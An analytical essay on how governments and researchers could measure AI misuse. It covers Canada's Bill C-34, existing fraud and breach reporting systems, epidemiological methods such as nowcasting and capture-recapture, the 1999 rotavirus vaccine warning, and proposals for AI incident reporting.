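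Canada's government introduced an online safety bill in June 2026. It was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's premier had asked for rules on when AI companies must contact the police, but House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would only require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP. The guidelines would apply to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That test is looser than the one OpenAI applied in 2025 because it does not include imminence or a plan.

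The bill would bind chatbot companies more firmly on two other points. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The company must also file a "digital safety plan" with the commission, which would include:

- its criteria, if it has any, for notifying the police about a dangerous user
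- the number of notifications it made in the period
- the police forces it notified, and the circumstances

This could become the first regular, legally required count of one kind of AI misuse that AI companies see. The criteria would come with the count, so an analyst could check whether a rise followed a change in the rules. FinCEN's and NCMEC's totals don't allow this. But the plan doesn't have to say how many accounts the company reviewed or what the police found. For social media services, the bill keeps the circumstances of notifications out of the published version of the plan, but allows the number of notifications to appear unless it could prejudice an investigation.

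The count would miss many AI systems. The bill covers only chatbot services that communicate over the internet, are publicly accessible and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and only if they are large or the government designates them. This excludes models running on a user's own computer and, most likely, voice-cloning tools.

Sharma, the attorney general, wants Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill together would be enough.

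### Objections to reporting users

People tell chatbots things they would not tell the police, and reporting duties give companies a reason to read those conversations. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will push companies to monitor conversations more closely and disclose more of them to the police. The Justice Department lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

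The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the bill does not require general monitoring, and the bill itself says that nothing in it requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses a violent intention unless some program checks what users write. The bill also exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with a chatbot.

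The objection about fines is weaker. The bill's list of what chatbot companies must do to "act responsibly" does not include notifying the police, so a fine for staying silent looks unlikely. Lawsuits like British Columbia's probably create more pressure. A company can expect to be sued after a death it might have prevented, and it has less to fear from calling the police needlessly. Banks face a similar imbalance, and they file reports whenever in doubt.

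When very few users are planning attacks, even a low error rate can make most referrals false alarms. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them write about an attack they are planning. If the company refers 90 of those 100, but also one in 10,000 other users, the police receive about 10,090 names, and fewer than 1% of them belong to planners. With a much stricter test, the company might refer 50 of the planners and only 100 other people. A third of the names would then belong to planners, but the company would miss the other 50. These numbers are invented, and no company has published the real ones.

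The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A referral to a crisis line does little harm to an innocent user, while armed officers at the door could be dangerous. That is a good reason to use crisis services in doubtful cases and keep police referrals for the worst ones. Doing so would also keep the number of police referrals small enough for someone to read every case.

Some users may respond to reporting by moving to a model that nobody monitors. Someone technically skilled and careful probably would, and the company could then no longer see what that person was doing. The Tumbler Ridge shooter stayed with the same company, where she had a second account after her ban, though one case can't show how common that is. An attacker who plans for months has more reason to switch than someone in a crisis who uses whatever app is already on the phone, so switching would probably distort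 a count of police referrals less than a count of hackers' accounts.

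## Finding a real trend in incomplete and late reports

An analyst looking for a trend in AI misuse could draw on at least seven collections of reports, two of them voluntary.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | AI mark | Known errors | Lag | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports (FinCEN) | Banks and other financial firms | Suspicious payments above a set amount | Optional search term for deepfakes | Filers forget the term or choose another; ten firms file almost half of all reports | 3½ to 25 months for trend studies | FinCEN and investigators; the public gets totals and studies |
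| FBI complaints (IC3) | Victims, voluntarily | The victim's decision to complain | Any mention of AI | Victims overlook AI, or mention it when the fraudster used none | 3 months after the year ends | The FBI; the public gets yearly totals |
| CyberTipline (NCMEC) | Online services | Knowledge of apparent child abuse material | One "Generative AI" option | Amazon's false matches; companies leave most AI-made files unmarked | Weeks for a first total, months for a correction | NCMEC and police; the public gets totals |
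| CIRCIA reports (CISA), not yet in force | Critical infrastructure operators | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | No question about AI in the 2024 proposal | Victims rarely see whether the attacker used AI | None yet; the law requires quarterly findings | CISA and partner agencies; the public gets anonymised findings |
| Breach notices, as in Japan | Almost any organisation with personal data | Theft or exposure of that data | None | One supplier's breach can lead to hundreds of notices | About two weeks in October 2026 | The regulator; the public gets counts |
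| Laws on AI developers (EU, California, New York) | Mainly developers of the most capable models | Severe harm, usually after it has happened | Unnecessary, but misuse and malfunction share a category | Very few cases of misuse qualify | Days to the authority; up to a year or more to the public | Authorities; the two states publish yearly summaries |
| AI companies' threat reports | The companies, voluntarily | The company's choice | Unnecessary | Companies pick the cases and can't see private copies of models | About 2 to 5 months in known cases | The company; the public gets selected cases |

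Legal reporting deadlines nearly always run from the discovery of an incident. Outsiders mostly get totals, though some American breach notices are public. None of the seven appears to publish a count of AI-assisted incidents by the month they happened, the figure an analyst would most want.

The systems differ most in what the reporter can see, from a bank's payment records to an AI company's log of the user's requests. They also differ in how quickly they produce figures, but the fastest figures are not the best, as with NCMEC's half-year total.

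Public health and drug safety agencies have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Four of their methods could help here, though each is prone to a different kind of error.

### Estimating this month's total from early reports

Nowcasting estimates the current total from the reports that have arrived so far. If 40% of a month's reports usually arrive within that month, and 200 have arrived, the estimate is 200 / 0.4 = 500. If 70% usually arrive by the end of the second month, the analyst then divides the updated count by 0.7.

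The analyst calculates the 40% from older months, for which nearly all the reports have arrived. This requires each report to have both the date of the event and the date the report arrived. Japan's privacy commission published its breach notices only by month of arrival, so nobody outside the commission can work out when the break-ins behind the October jump took place.

The share of incidents reported early can be small and unstable. Xu, Sun and Zhao's *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) analyses 859 American data breaches from 2018 to 2023, which a non-profit had collected from company announcements, the press and government agencies. By the end of 2022, 91 breaches from that January had become public. Only 5 of them were public by the end of January, and another 18 became public in February. Of the 75 February breaches that eventually became public, 10 did so that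 month.

The first-month share was therefore 5.5% for January and 13% for February. Applying January's share to February's first ten reports would have given an estimate of 182 breaches, more than twice the number eventually found. Xu and colleagues counted 155 breaches that both happened and became public in December 2022. At January's share, that implies about 2,800 breaches that month, over three times as many as in their whole six-year collection. Reporting may have sped up, or some of the dates may have been wrong.

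Their own model is more flexible than a fixed percentage because it lets the expected number of reports vary with the calendar month and the delay. It gives a range as well as a single estimate. On simulated data, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true numbers, which is useful but far from exact. The model leaves out breaches that take more than a year to come to light.

A change in reporting speed produces a false trend. Suppose 500 incidents happen every month, but after a government warning companies file sooner, so that 250 reports arrive in the first month instead of 200. An analyst who still assumes that 40% of reports arrive in the first month will estimate 625 incidents, a 25% rise that didn't happen. This may have happened in Japan in October 2026.

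Incidents are often marked as involving AI only after the first report, so an analyst has to estimate that delay separately, using dated updates. A nowcast based only on how quickly first reports arrive would estimate the total number of break-ins correctly but greatly undercount those involving AI.

### Comparing shares within one database

Drug safety agencies collect reports of side effects, often without knowing how many people took each drug. Disproportionality analysis works without that number by comparing shares of reports within the database. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) calculated the share of reports about one drug that concerned a particular condition, then divided it by the same share for all drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database of side effects.

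For AI misuse, a type of crime can replace the drug, and the AI mark can replace the side effect. These numbers are invented and concern phone calls in which a fraudster poses as a relative in trouble.

| | With AI mark | Without AI mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-relative calls | 60 (a) | 1,940 (b) | 2,000 |
| All other fraud reports | 980 (c) | 97,020 (d) | 98,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, in its now usual form with all other reports as the comparison, is

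PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 1% = 3

Victims of fake-relative calls mention AI three times as often as other fraud victims. This ratio, like the marked share of reports, doesn't change when fraud or reporting rises equally for all types of fraud.

Evans and colleagues counted a combination as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would likely produce, and here it is about 74. They tried these thresholds on 15 new drugs and got 481 signals in three years. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation. An agency that screened fraud reports this way would also need people to sort through the results.

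The ratio measures reporting, so it can't show how common cloned voices are. Comparing fake-relative calls with reports of other phone scams would show whether phone calls themselves make victims suspect AI. If 3% of the other scam reports also mention AI, the ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the whole database and using narrower groups only as a check, because a narrow comparison can hide a real effect as well as remove a false one.

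A flood of reports about one problem can also hide another, which drug safety researchers call masking. Suppose one company adds 9,000 reports mistakenly marked as AI to the "other" row. Cell c rises to 9,980, the row total rises to 107,000, and the row's AI share rises from 1% to 9.3%. The ratio for fake-relative calls falls from 3 to 0.32, although nothing about those calls has changed. Amazon's million reports could have distorted any comparison based on the CyberTipline's AI total in the same way.

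Publicity about a drug leads doctors to report more of the side effect in question. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest following the ratio over time and comparing the periods before and after the publicity. That would also work for deepfake alerts if the agency records when it issues them.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches.

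Suppose that banks report 1,000 AI-assisted frauds, victims report 500, and 50 frauds appear on both lists. The banks therefore reported 10% of the frauds on the victims' list. If they also reported 10% of all frauds, the total is

N = (1,000 × 500) / 50 = 10,000

Of these, 8,550 appear on neither list. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a corrected formula, which adds one to the size of each list and to the number of matches, then subtracts one from the result. Here it gives a total of about 9,830. The correction matters more when there are few matches.

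The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other, which is often untrue. Doctors are more likely to report severe illnesses, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*. An English study, *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden of norovirus outbreaks*, raises the concern that the same official may notify two bodies about one outbreak. A fraud victim who loses a house deposit will probably tell both the bank and the FBI, and the bank may suggest the FBI complaint.

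The estimate comes out too low because large frauds are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 frauds are large, and banks report 40% of those while victims report 20%. Of the 8,000 small ones, banks report 2.5% and victims 1.25%. The lists again contain 1,000 and 500 frauds, but the expected matches are now 160 large frauds plus 2 or 3 small ones, instead of 50 in total. The formula then gives about 3,100 frauds, less than a third of the true total.

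The estimate can also be too high. If victims who have told their bank don't bother to tell the FBI, there will be too few matches. Spelling mistakes can hide matches too. If clerks recognise only 40 of the 50 matches, the estimate rises from 10,000 to 12,500.

Dutch researchers tried the method on ransomware in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025). They matched three lists for 2019 to 2022: police reports, the clients of a firm that helps victims recover, and the victims named on the gangs' own websites. For companies with more than 250 employees, the lists contained 57 different attacks. The police knew of 48 and the recovery firm of 11, with 10 in common. Those two lists alone would give an estimate of 53, fewer than the 57 already known, probably because the recovery firm sent many of its clients to the police.

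The police list and the gangs' websites give 91. Meurs and colleagues used all three lists in a model that allows for links between pairs of lists, and estimated 138. The difference is a good reason to use a third list, which *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French studies, also strongly recommends. Meurs and colleagues judged their estimate of 2,373 attacks on small companies unreliable. Only 10 of the 303 small-company attacks in the police list appeared in either of the others.

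They also write that large companies reported 41.4% of attacks to the police. That figure matches the share of attacks on at least one of the three lists, 57 of 138. The police had 48 of the 138, or about 35%.

The US government could match FBI complaints that mention AI with bank reports that carry the deepfake term, but outsiders can't see the bank reports. Even with perfect matching, the government could estimate only the number of frauds in which someone could have noticed AI. If a cloned voice fools both the customer and the bank, neither report will mention AI. Adding a third set of reports that also depends on someone noticing AI wouldn't help.

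### Investigating a few reports thoroughly

Sentinel sampling means examining a small, chosen set of reports or reporters in depth to estimate a rate, such as how often an AI mark is missing or wrong.

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 fraud reports, and 400 of them are marked as involving AI. Investigators pick 100 marked reports and 500 unmarked ones at random. They interview the victims, examine any recordings and ask AI companies about the accounts involved. They confirm AI misuse in 60 of the marked reports and 15 of the unmarked ones.

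Scaled up, that makes 240 real cases among the 400 marked reports and 588 among the 19,600 unmarked ones, or 828 in all. The mark's sensitivity is 240 / 828, or 29%. The other 160 marks are false, a false-mark rate of about 0.8% among the 19,172 reports without AI misuse. AI played a part in about 4% of the frauds, about twice the 2% that were marked.

The estimate depends heavily on those 15 unmarked cases. A sample of 500 could contain 15 by chance if the true rate were anywhere from about 1.7% to 4.9%. The number of missed cases could therefore be between 330 and 960, and the sensitivity between 20% and 42%. Narrowing that range would mean investigating many more unmarked reports, nearly all of which have nothing to do with AI. An agency can't learn how much reporters miss by checking only the marked reports, though one with a small staff will be tempted to do so.

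Repeating the exercise each year would show whether a rise in marks reflects a rise in misuse. If marks increased from 400 to 600, and a new sample found that 60% of them were still right but that AI misuse had fallen to 2.4% of unmarked reports, the estimated total would be 826. That is about the same as before, so the extra marks would mean that reporters had become better at recognising misuse.

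Investigators can be fooled as well, so the result is still a minimum. They would also need evidence that many victims don't keep, such as a recording of the call.

An agency can instead follow the same reporters over time. The closest medical example is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, described in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that also arrange their members' care, and it grew to ten organisations with more than nine million members. Researchers can link each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses, so they can find a side effect that no doctor suspected. A fixed group of banks would not represent all banks, but new banks joining the system could not cause a rise in that group's reports.

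### The rotavirus vaccine warning of 1999

One partly mandatory reporting system gave an early warning about a vaccine. On 31 August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children and at the time put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. Ten and a half months later, on 16 July 1999, CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine because the system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it.

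The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Manufacturers must pass on any suspected side effect they hear about, while the government only encourages doctors to report. CDC and the drug regulator were already watching for intussusception. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed it. The difference could easily have been chance, but the package insert mentioned intussusception and VAERS had a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a later review.

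VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four for all other vaccines, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). CDC then asked Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in California, for data and began two larger studies.

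The count was not alarming by itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the notice that announced the postponement, compared it with the number expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks after those doses added up to about 28,800 years of infant life. Hospital records from New York gave a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, so about 15 cases would be expected within a week of a dose even if the vaccine caused none. VAERS had 11 reports of cases in that period.

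But doctors did not report every case, and the reported cases clustered soon after vaccination. Of the 15 infants, 13 fell ill after their first dose and 12 within a week of a dose. Two other sources also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At Kaiser, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, and in Minnesota it was 292, both around six times the New York rate. Both rates were based on a handful of infants, and neither was statistically significant. CDC acted anyway because the three sources agreed, more data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

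The larger studies confirmed the danger. In one, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as others to develop the condition three to seven days after the first dose, and in the other they were 30 times as likely. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, and in October 1999 the government's advisers dropped their recommendation. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later used capture-recapture to estimate that VAERS had received 47% of the cases. At that rate, the 11 early reports would represent about 23 cases, above the 15 expected by chance.

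Several conditions helped CDC, and most are missing for AI misuse.

| What CDC had in 1999 | The situation for AI misuse |
|---|---|
| A specific problem to watch for, with its own search term | FinCEN has a term for deepfakes; CISA's draft form has no question about AI |
| X-ray images that confirmed all 15 cases | No test reliably proves that a face or voice came from AI |
| Illness within days of a dose | Fraud and break-ins can stay hidden for months |
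| The number of doses and the normal rate of the illness | Outsiders don't know how often people use AI tools, or how often they misuse them |
| Staff who phoned doctors and parents about the reports | Most receivers get far too many reports to do this |
| A second source, already collecting data | The FBI and FinCEN have published no joint figures on deepfakes |
| A cheap precaution: postponing a vaccine until November | A public warning is cheap, but nobody can recall software that people have already copied |

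The vaccine also caused harm often enough to notice, about once per 10,000 doses. CDC contrasts this with paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, which occurred about once per million doses, and says that illnesses with a slow onset are harder to trace. Every system in the first table would probably miss a new kind of AI-assisted fraud that affected ten people a year.

### Public databases of AI incidents

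Volunteers and international bodies also collect AI incidents without a law requiring reports. The AI Incident Database, which includes near harms, and AIAAIC, an independent repository, both accept submissions from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. One enthusiastic volunteer could therefore increase the count.

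These databases mostly contain what journalists have written about. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether statistical methods could turn such material into a reliable picture. Their paper, from April 2026, borrows from the way governments described the COVID-19 pandemic when case counts were poor. It sorts each kind of AI incident into six phases:

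- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
- endemic, meaning common and steady, and still uncontrolled
- endemic but under some control
- rare because controls work

To assign a phase, they corrected the AI Incident Database's counts for late reporting, divided them by a measure of how much people used the technology, and adjusted for media attention where they thought it necessary. Then they used software to look for points where the pattern changed.

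Self-driving cars provided a test because California requires companies to report collisions within ten days and to state how many miles their cars have driven. The public database had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. From 2019 onwards it recorded zero to four a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and shifting one by up to six months hardly raised it.

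The phases agreed in only 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The paper counts 85 months in a period that has 74, so these figures may be off, but a correction is unlikely to make the match strong. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall between late 2020 and late 2024 while the raw count stayed flat, though the fall was not statistically significant. Mileage still matters, because a flat count means a much lower incident rate if the cars are driving ten times as far.

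The second case was deepfakes, with 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. There was no mandatory record to compare them with and no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that GitHub users had given eight deepfake programs, and used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. After these adjustments, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023.

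If right, that would be a year's early warning, but the analysis was retrospective. GitHub stars mostly reflect interest among programmers and don't capture people who clone voices on paid websites. The result held when the researchers varied the model's settings, but this can't show whether stars were a sensible measure.

They conclude that software can't assign the phases alone and that experts should do it, using the data as one input. They tried this on self-driving cars and found the main changes in California by reading the database's reports. This is only weak support for the method, since they had also analysed the state's collision records. A fairer test would give the reports to people who hadn't seen those records.

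The paper also describes what happens when a database makes a strong claim. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### Credible and false alarms

False alarms caused by a new form are the easiest to recognise, as long as the receiver publishes the date of the change. If an agency adds an AI checkbox in March, the number of reports marked as involving AI will probably jump that month for many crimes at once, including ones in which AI has little use, such as stealing cheques from the post. A real new method should raise the numbers for only some crimes. The agency could also keep counting the old way for a few months, for example by searching the free text, and compare the two counts.

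Publicity is harder to deal with because a warning may prompt people to report real cases. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with 15 in early July. All 112 infants had fallen ill before mid-August, and reviewers confirmed most of the cases. The news had prompted reports of earlier illnesses, so a chart by date of report would show a steep rise in the months after CDC had told doctors to stop using the vaccine. A chart by date of illness would avoid this, and charting breach notices by date of breach would help in the same way.

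An analyst can check whether one filer is responsible for a trend by recalculating it without that filer. Suppose AI marks rise from 1,000 in one quarter to 1,600 in the next, and one bank's count goes from 200 to 820. The total is up 60%, but the other banks' combined total fell from 800 to 780. The analyst could also count how many banks used the mark at least once, since a scam that is spreading should reach more of them.

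Dropping the large filer's reports could also remove the first sign of a new method, because criminals may try it on one bank before moving to others. Someone should phone that bank before deciding whether to do that. If the bank has introduced new reporting software, the rise probably means little, but 620 customers telling the same story about a cloned voice would justify a warning within days.

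An agency that watches many series will also get some alarms by chance. Checking each of FinCEN's eighty or so search terms monthly would make about 960 checks a year. If a term crossed the alarm threshold by chance once in a hundred checks, the agency would get nearly ten false alarms a year even if no crime changed. Requiring a rise to last two months would remove most of them but delay real alarms by a month.

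The most convincing evidence of a real trend would be a rise in both victims' complaints and AI companies' records of closed accounts, with a sample of investigated cases to confirm that AI was involved. Waiting for all of that would often make the warning too late to be useful. Advice to hang up and call a relative back on a known number does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, so an agency can give it after a few well-documented cases. A claim that AI fraud has doubled needs much better evidence, especially if legislators are likely to act on it.

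## Designing a report that would show AI misuse

Statistical methods can't recover information that nobody recorded, and most of the forms behind the existing counts include at most one question about AI. Researchers and policy groups have proposed new kinds of AI incident report to collect the missing information. They agree that governments need more reports, but disagree about who should have to file them, who should receive them and whether an event must have caused harm to be reportable.

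### The main proposals

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries, among them aviation, rail, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- its purpose, which may be to learn from incidents or to hold someone responsible
- who reports and who receives the reports
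- whether it covers safety, security or civil rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the receiver does with the reports

The purpose of incident reporting affects most of the other design choices. Early warning depends on learning, but Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer what went wrong.

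Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more specific plan in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals would be encouraged to report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own simple channel. One body would set minimum requirements for every agency's form. The follow-up, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of harm, its cause and severity, the safeguards in place, and technical documents about the AI system.

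Bommasani and colleagues also favour combining mandatory reports from AI developers with voluntary ones from users, but would start with a short list of harms. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an entirely voluntary US reporting hub.

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes that regulators file AI incidents in the financial sector in a partly public global database. The proposal covers trading systems that disturb markets, not criminals who clone voices. An incident would count if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5% or trading volume by more than 20% from its 30-day average.

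| Proposal | Who files | Who receives | Events that harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Organisations must; professionals and the public may | A body independent of the company | Near misses mandatory, unsafe conditions voluntary |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers must; users may | A government agency, which shares reports with others | Not at first, unless the initial list of harms includes them |
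| Croxton and colleagues | Anyone may | A US standards agency | Included |
| Gupta and colleagues | Financial regulators | A global database | Only if trades disturb the market |

Gupta and colleagues would also leave out dates, to protect firms' trading strategies. An analyst could then compare kinds of incident but could not tell whether any kind was increasing. Their test used 2,999 synthetic incidents. It shows that software can find patterns in such data, but not that real reports would contain them. For fraud, publishing the month but not the exact time would protect most firms and still let analysts see the trend.

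### Adding questions to old forms or opening a new channel

The argument for a new reporting channel is that some incidents fit no existing form. For example, a chatbot user's failed attempt to make a weapon involves no suspicious payment or stolen data. In *AI incident reporting*, a proposal for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane warns that the government could learn about new harms from the news. He suggests that the technology ministry pilot a database, which could eventually collect every regulator's AI reports.

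A new channel would also be cheap for the government to run. Croxton and colleagues estimate that theirs would cost $10–25 million a year. But it would start with no reports, and an analyst would not know how many incidents its users had not reported. Banks and hospitals already file reports in the existing systems, as the law requires, and the total number of reports gives a denominator.

People also tend to report a problem to whoever is nearest. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. A fraud victim is more likely to call the bank than a national AI office, so the bank's form is a better place for the question.

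The drawback of using existing forms is that each agency will write its own AI question. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with their own cyber reporting requirements, and the answers to that many different questions would be hard to combine. Dixon and Frase found this problem in American health care, where voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. At an AI roundtable in April 2026, participants asked US financial regulators for more consistent incident reporting, according to a summary by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, 2026).

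The best compromise is probably a single set of AI questions that every agency adds to its own form, plus a small voluntary channel for events that fit none of those forms. The questions should include a free-text narrative so that investigators can find new methods, because a menu can count only those its designers already know. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, compare two reports that US banks file. The currency report has fixed fields and covers cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. The suspicious activity report (SAR) has a free-text narrative, which makes it harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

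### A regulator or a neutral body

Aviation has the best-known neutral receiver. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

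The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the agency that punished pilots could not also receive their confessions, and suggested NASA instead. Since then the FAA has paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and NASA has run it. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it has learned. Wei and Heim put the total number of reports at more than two million.

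Copying the airline reporting scheme doesn't guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI companies might behave more like railways than airlines, because they compete fiercely, they are reluctant to disclose technical details, and their workers have almost no unions to help run a scheme as airline unions do.

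Croxton and colleagues chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because it works closely with companies and has no power to punish them, but a regulator can require reports and penalise companies that hide incidents. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, perhaps because companies became more careful. They add that a regulator may not want many reports, since these can make its supervision look poor.

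The two arrangements can coexist for AI misuse. FinCEN and CISA should keep their mandatory reports, since moving them would interrupt the data series and end the legal duty to report. A neutral body would be more useful for AI companies' accounts of failed safeguards, which they would hesitate to send to an agency that could fine them. It could also pass questions between banks and AI developers without either having to trust the other with its customers' names.

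### Reporting near misses

Near misses are much more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Because near misses are more frequent, trends in them show up sooner, and staff are usually more willing to discuss a mistake that did no harm.

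Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for near misses but voluntary for hazards (unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event), so that the receiver isn't overwhelmed. Bommasani and colleagues also worry about too many reports and would begin with a narrow definition, then widen it as officials learn what it misses. Wei and Heim note that most near-miss systems are voluntary, and that specialists agree on not punishing people who report their own near misses.

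The disagreement over reporting near misses matters less for banks, which already have to report attempted frauds. Adding a question about AI use to their existing form would cover near misses without requiring more reports. The disagreement matters more for AI developers, who may refuse thousands of worrying requests a day. A developer could report totals for most of these and write a separate report only when a user kept trying to get around refusals or had apparently begun to gather materials or choose a target.

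Someone would have to define which events must be reported. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns national security, would have AI providers do this in advance, so that staff are not debating definitions during an emergency. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no working criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

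Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. That exemption would be a poor fit for misuse, because the reports are supposed to reveal crimes that the testers did not think to test for.

### Protecting people who report

Besides keeping a pilot's name secret, the FAA normally waives the penalty if the pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA, though it may still record the violation. Two of the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* are that the pilot must report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it, and must have no violation on record from the previous five years. Crimes and deliberate violations do not qualify.

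The equivalent of the pilot is the bank employee who accepted a forged passport, or the engineer whose filter let a dangerous request through. Financial firms would like similar terms. Participants at a March 2026 AI roundtable suggested that regulators "permit confidential non-punitive incident reporting" (summary in FSOC, 2026).

US law already protects banks from lawsuits over the SARs they file. But regulators can still penalise a bank for weak identity checks, and an honest answer about a deepfake could draw attention to those checks. Evidence from health care suggests that legal protection could encourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

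Too much protection would hide things the public needs to know. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects secret. The protection should therefore cover the report and leave the underlying conduct open to challenge. A regulator could not use a bank's answer about AI as evidence against the bank, but could still find its weak identity checks during an ordinary inspection. A victim could still sue, using the bank's ordinary records.

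Aviation's reporting terms also affect the numbers, because pilots have the strongest reason to report when they fear a penalty. ASRS reports therefore reflect what pilots worry about as well as what happens in the air. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often mistake the reports for statistically valid data. ASRS is a good model for discovering a new method of fraud, but not for measuring how fast the method is spreading.

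Croxton and colleagues propose the cheaper incentive of giving contributors earlier or fuller access to the shared data. FinCEN could do something similar by telling banks each month which AI methods other banks had reported. Employees might then have a reason to fill in the form carefully.

### An early notice and a full report

A short first notice followed by a fuller report suits AI misuse well, because the reporter usually learns about the AI's role last. Frase and Dixon recommend quick reports with basic details after severe incidents, followed by an analysis of the cause. Dixon and Frase note that some of the information they list may emerge only after an investigation. They want an independent agency, like the one that investigates US plane crashes, to investigate the most important cases.

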